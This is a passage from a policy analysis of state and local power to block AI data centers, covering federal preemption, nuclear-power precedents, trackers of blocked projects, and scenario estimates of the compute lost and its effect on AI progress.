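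The federal government can also buy or condemn private land, making it federal land, where local zoning often does not apply. But the military generally needs authorization from Congress to acquire land, and a landowner could dispute whether a mostly commercial data center serves a military purpose. Acquiring land would also be slower than using land the government already owns.

### Does a state's motive matter?

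If Congress preempted state regulation of AI but left siting to the states, as the March framework recommends, a state that feared AI might refuse data centers and give electricity costs as its reason. Two Supreme Court cases on nuclear power suggest how judges might respond.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), utilities challenged a California law that stopped new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court said that a state ban based on safety would be invalid because federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government. But states had kept their traditional authority over whether a plant is needed and what it costs. California argued that without a disposal method, plants might have to shut down or become unexpectedly expensive. The Court accepted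 this economic reason and upheld the law without trying to determine the legislature's true motive.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to uphold Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit under private land had argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore, which federal law regulates. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, relied on the fact that the state had regulated mining and refused to investigate why. Three more justices agreed that the ban was valid but did not join his broader warning against examining motives. The three dissenters would have let the company argue that the ban was an indirect attempt to regulate radiation safety.

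These cases don't address AI, but they suggest that a state could refuse data centers because of their effects on electricity bills, water or land, even if some legislators also hoped to slow AI. A law that banned only data centers that train the most capable models would be much more vulnerable, because it would regulate AI development on its face. A state whose leaders openly call electricity a pretext would also face some risk, because no majority in the 2019 decision ruled out considering motive. Bernard's finding that state data center bills almost never object to AI itself would help states on this point.

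Congress could also write a stricter law than the nuclear one, forbidding any state action that has the effect of limiting AI development, whatever the state's reason. Courts might then strike down a moratorium even if the state had a good economic reason for it.

### After the November election

Many of the Democrats who won in November 2026 promised to restrict data centers. Once Democrats control both houses in January, a bill to override local refusals would need their leaders to bring it to a vote, and would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans keep the House until January 3, but they could not pass such a bill in the Senate before then without Democratic help.

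Some Democrats will support faster construction. The permitting act got 15 Democratic votes in the Senate, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer's, and 46 in the House, even though House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries opposed it. But the act mostly concerns federal reviews of energy and transport projects. It would be much harder to persuade the same members to force a data center on a town that had voted against it.

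The new majorities will also have trouble protecting local control by statute, because Trump can veto their bills and an override takes two-thirds of each house. They can more easily add protections to spending or defense bills that Trump wants to sign, or refuse to renew parts of the Defense Production Act when they expire.

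## How much computing power the states can hold back

Congress has left local refusals on private land in place, so their national effect depends on how much computing power they stop and how much of it developers build elsewhere. In almost every case so far, the developer had a way around the government that opposed it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Power the government used | Way around it |
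|---|---|---|
| New York's pause | Delay | Stay below 50 MW, or build in another state |
| Trenton's charter amendment | Stop | Get permits and start building before the vote |
| San Marcos's ban | Stop | Build in the county, outside the city limits |
| Ohio and Virginia's electricity terms | Price and condition | Pay, or generate power on site |
| Texas's emergency rules | Switch off | Install full backup power |
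| Texas's audit | Delay | Build in another state, or off the grid |
| Tucson's refusal of water | Stop | Cool with air and buy groundwater rights |
| Memphis's air permit for xAI | Condition | Put the next turbines in Mississippi |
| Boulder City's refusal | Stop | Move to federal land |

A large company can easily afford Ohio's minimum charge, which adds less than 1% to the yearly cost of a site. A developer that leaves Texas during the audit loses far more, because it gives up its place in the grid queue and has to start again with another utility. That is probably why the Texas audit has delayed more computing power than any town's ban. None of these state or local governments has switched off an AI data center that was already running.

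### Counting the blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, keeps the best-known count of data-center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It found 48 in 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 more in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion. Local opposition blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

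Other trackers get very different numbers. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only canceled projects and still has a larger total. Heatmap's *America's AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026) compares its count with one from RegLayer, a regulatory data service. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that a third tracker, Relae, found 16 cancellations in the third quarter.

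| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–June | Blocked or delayed | 120 | $198 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Canceled after local opposition | 107 by mid-October | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Canceled after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
| RegLayer | January to mid-October | Major projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked | 47 | – |

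For the third quarter alone, Heatmap's figure is about $130 billion, twice Relae's. Heatmap's count of cancellations in 2025 also rose from an early 25, reported by Gizmodo, to 108 by October 2026. Heatmap may have found more cases or widened its definition.

Data Center Watch's totals have several weaknesses. They combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and a project that stays delayed for two quarters might count twice. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, did separate the two, listing $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed, so over 70% of the value was only delayed. The group sells its project-level data, which makes the totals hard to check, and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion for 2025.

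It is also hard to know how much of a delay local opposition causes. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centers due in 2026 to be late, and it listed power constraints and equipment shortages alongside local opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

However, trackers cannot count projects that developers never proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that acted before any developer applied, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium through 2031.

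### From dollars to gigawatts

Dollar totals say little about compute until someone converts them to power, and the answer depends on whether the announced price includes chips. Here are three rough ways to convert Heatmap's 2026 figures:

- With chips, at the $40 billion per GW used earlier: $260 billion ≈ 6.5 GW.
- Without chips, at about $12 billion per GW, which is Project Blue's announced cost divided by its first phase: $260 billion ≈ 22 GW.
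- By number of projects: Heatmap's first 25 cancellations for 2025 totaled at least 4.7 GW, or 188 MW each, and 107 projects of that size make 20 GW.

The higher estimates seem more likely, since developers often announce only the price of the buildings, and their tenants buy the chips. But many of the canceled projects might never have opened. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that only 33% of a 241 GW national pipeline was under active development at the end of 2025, and analysts cited by Heatmap consider only 35% of planned data centers credible. If the canceled projects were typical, local opposition in 2026 stopped about 7 GW that would otherwise have been built, and developers will build some of that elsewhere.

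AI companies still kept building quickly. Globaia (2026), which republishes site data from Epoch AI, shows that the power of computing hardware at the large AI data centers Epoch tracks worldwide rose from 7.5 GW in January 2026 to 13.3 GW in September, an increase of about 7.5 GW when cooling and other overhead are included. The real capacity that opponents removed was therefore probably similar to what opened at these sites in eight months, but the two aren't directly comparable because most of the canceled projects would have opened in 2028 or later.

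### Where the largest AI data centers are

Epoch AI now covers 99 AI data centers, with 15.7 GW of computing hardware and 20.4 GW in total, slightly more than the count used earlier. The table lists Epoch AI's five largest operating sites and the five largest planned ones from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table's figures cover computing hardware only.

| State | Site | Late 2026 | When complete |
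|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Indiana | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Texas | Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | – |
| Ohio | Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | – |
| Georgia | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | – |
| Wisconsin | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| New Mexico | Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | – | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
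| Louisiana | Hyperion (Meta) | – | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

The five largest operating sites account for 28% of the 15.7 GW, and each is in a different state. The five largest planned sites are also in five different states. Texas has the most sites in Epoch's data, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. No single state could therefore hold back most of the country's AI compute, though Texas comes closest.

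New York is a minor location by comparison. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* lists six planned data centers there as of February 2026, against 287 in Virginia and 170 in Texas. That count includes sites under construction and land that developers are holding for later.

Epoch says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, so it misses many smaller ones. Announced plans can be much bigger than what Epoch counts. For example, Cleanview, a data vendor, puts Hyperion's full size at 6,500 MW, four times Epoch's figure.

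### Two scenarios

Suppose that in January 2027 one state, or a group of five, stops all new data center projects and keeps the halt in place. Projects under construction continue, as they do under most moratoriums. No study has measured how many refused projects reopen elsewhere, so these scenarios depend on assumptions:

1. About 50 GW of real new projects would otherwise go ahead. A third of Wood Mackenzie's pipeline is 80 GW. From that, subtract the roughly 26 GW still to open at sites Epoch tracks (most are in the United States), and round down.
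2. These projects would open at an even 10 GW a year from 2028 to 2032.
3. Texas has 25% of them. This is the weakest input, because it comes from Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), a machine-compiled list of giant campuses.
4. The top five states have 50%. Texas and Ohio alone have about a third of the capacity on Keenable's list.
5. Other states can take about 10 GW of displaced projects over the period. Power, turbines and their own opposition limit them to that.
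6. Half of what is left goes abroad, and nobody builds the other half.

| | Texas alone | Five states together |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity refused | 12.5 GW | 25 GW |
| Moves to other states, about two years late | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Moves abroad | 1.25 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Never built | 1.25 GW | 7.5 GW |
| **Lost to the United States** | **2.5 GW** | **15 GW** |

Epoch's sites would reach about 46 GW when complete, including overhead, and the new projects would bring the total to 96 GW. The Texas halt would reduce that total by about 3%, and the five-state halt would reduce it by about 16%. The five states together refuse twice as much capacity as Texas does alone, but the loss is six times as large because the other states soon run out of room for displaced projects.

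The result depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which is how much of the blocked capacity other states could take. If they could take up to 20 GW, the country would lose nothing in the long run from a halt in Texas and 5 GW from a halt in five states. If they could take only 5 GW, it would lose 7.5 GW from the Texas halt and 20 GW from the five-state halt. The 50 GW figure may also be too low, since Cleanview counted 332 GW of planned capacity by June 2026, well above Wood Mackenzie's earlier total.

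How soon a halt takes effect matters as much as how much computing power it eventually blocks. By the time President Trump's term ends in January 2029, a five-state halt would have stopped only the projects due to open in 2028, or about 5 GW out of 56 GW, while sites already under construction continued to open. A state could act faster by withholding the last approval a finished site needs, as Texas did when its audit held up large loads with a planned peak demand of 6.6 GW.

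### How much delayed compute matters

AI developers can partly make up for missing compute by using what they have more efficiently. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

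A single modest site could do that much. The earlier 100 MW example matched about 205,000 H100 chips, each of which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If training uses 35% of that, which is a typical rate:

10²⁶ / (205,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 700,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training with 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice as long. Either way, a state can't stop a company from training a model like these by refusing it one more campus.

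But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims fit together, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each experiment uses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

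If labs' research compute fell by the same share as computing power in each scenario, and their research labor stayed the same, the Texas halt would slow software progress by about 1% and the five-state halt by about 8%. Losing half of all research compute would slow it by 27%. These figures could be too high, since a company short of chips can shift some from customers to researchers. They could also be too low, because AI now does part of the research labor and needs chips to do it.

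Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules restricting research compute. State controls on data centers are a poor way to do this, because a utility commission can't tell computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and the company decides which to cut.

Delay could matter more in a race between companies than in one between countries. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the record would more than triple during a one-year delay to a company's largest campus. The delay would hurt that company, but another company in the country would take the lead.

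### Could this restrain a federal executive?

Data Center Watch argued in its first report that local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays. The rest of the argument for state leverage is inference. A president who relies on AI for military or administrative work depends on private data centers, and their owners need zoning, electricity and air permits from officials the president can't fire. For example, if Mississippi had refused to permit xAI's turbines at the start, the refusal would have affected Grok, which xAI says the military uses for targeting.

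The same example shows that this leverage is narrow, because it depends on one company, one site and a power plant without permits. No single state would have the same leverage over a company that spread its model across several states and had permits for all its equipment.

There are also good reasons to doubt that states could restrain the executive by limiting total compute. Brookings points out that moratoriums do not slow projects already underway. Fortune describes companies building despite local votes. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it. Existing capacity is also very large. Northern Virginia alone has nearly 12% of the world's capacity at the biggest cloud companies' data centers, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, and no state has proposed closing it.

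The other objections are inferences, and the most important is that the government needs little compute. Suppose it gave each of its roughly 3.4 million civilian employees and active-duty troops constant use of a tenth of a current NVIDIA accelerator, which would be generous. At 23,200 accelerators per 100 MW, the 340,000 required would need about 1.5 GW, or 7% of the capacity Epoch tracks. Even the five-state halt would leave the government far more than that. The president could also try to use the Defense Production Act to put federal orders first, so that any shortage would affect private customers before the government.

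The states with the most compute might not want to restrain the president. In early December 2026, Republicans governed six of the eight states in the table of large sites, all but Wisconsin and New Mexico. That could change in January, when at least five of the eight get a new governor. Party isn't a perfect guide, since Republican Governor Abbott ordered the Texas audit, but he acted over electricity, water and the effects on neighbors. Holding up data centers in order to weaken a president would be a much bigger step for a governor, and a court would be more likely to stop it.

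Refusals could even leave states with less control. If private sites became scarce, more developers would accept the Army's terms and build on its bases with their own power plants, where counties and utility commissions would have little control over them. States would have no control over projects that moved abroad, although those would also be harder for a president to commandeer.
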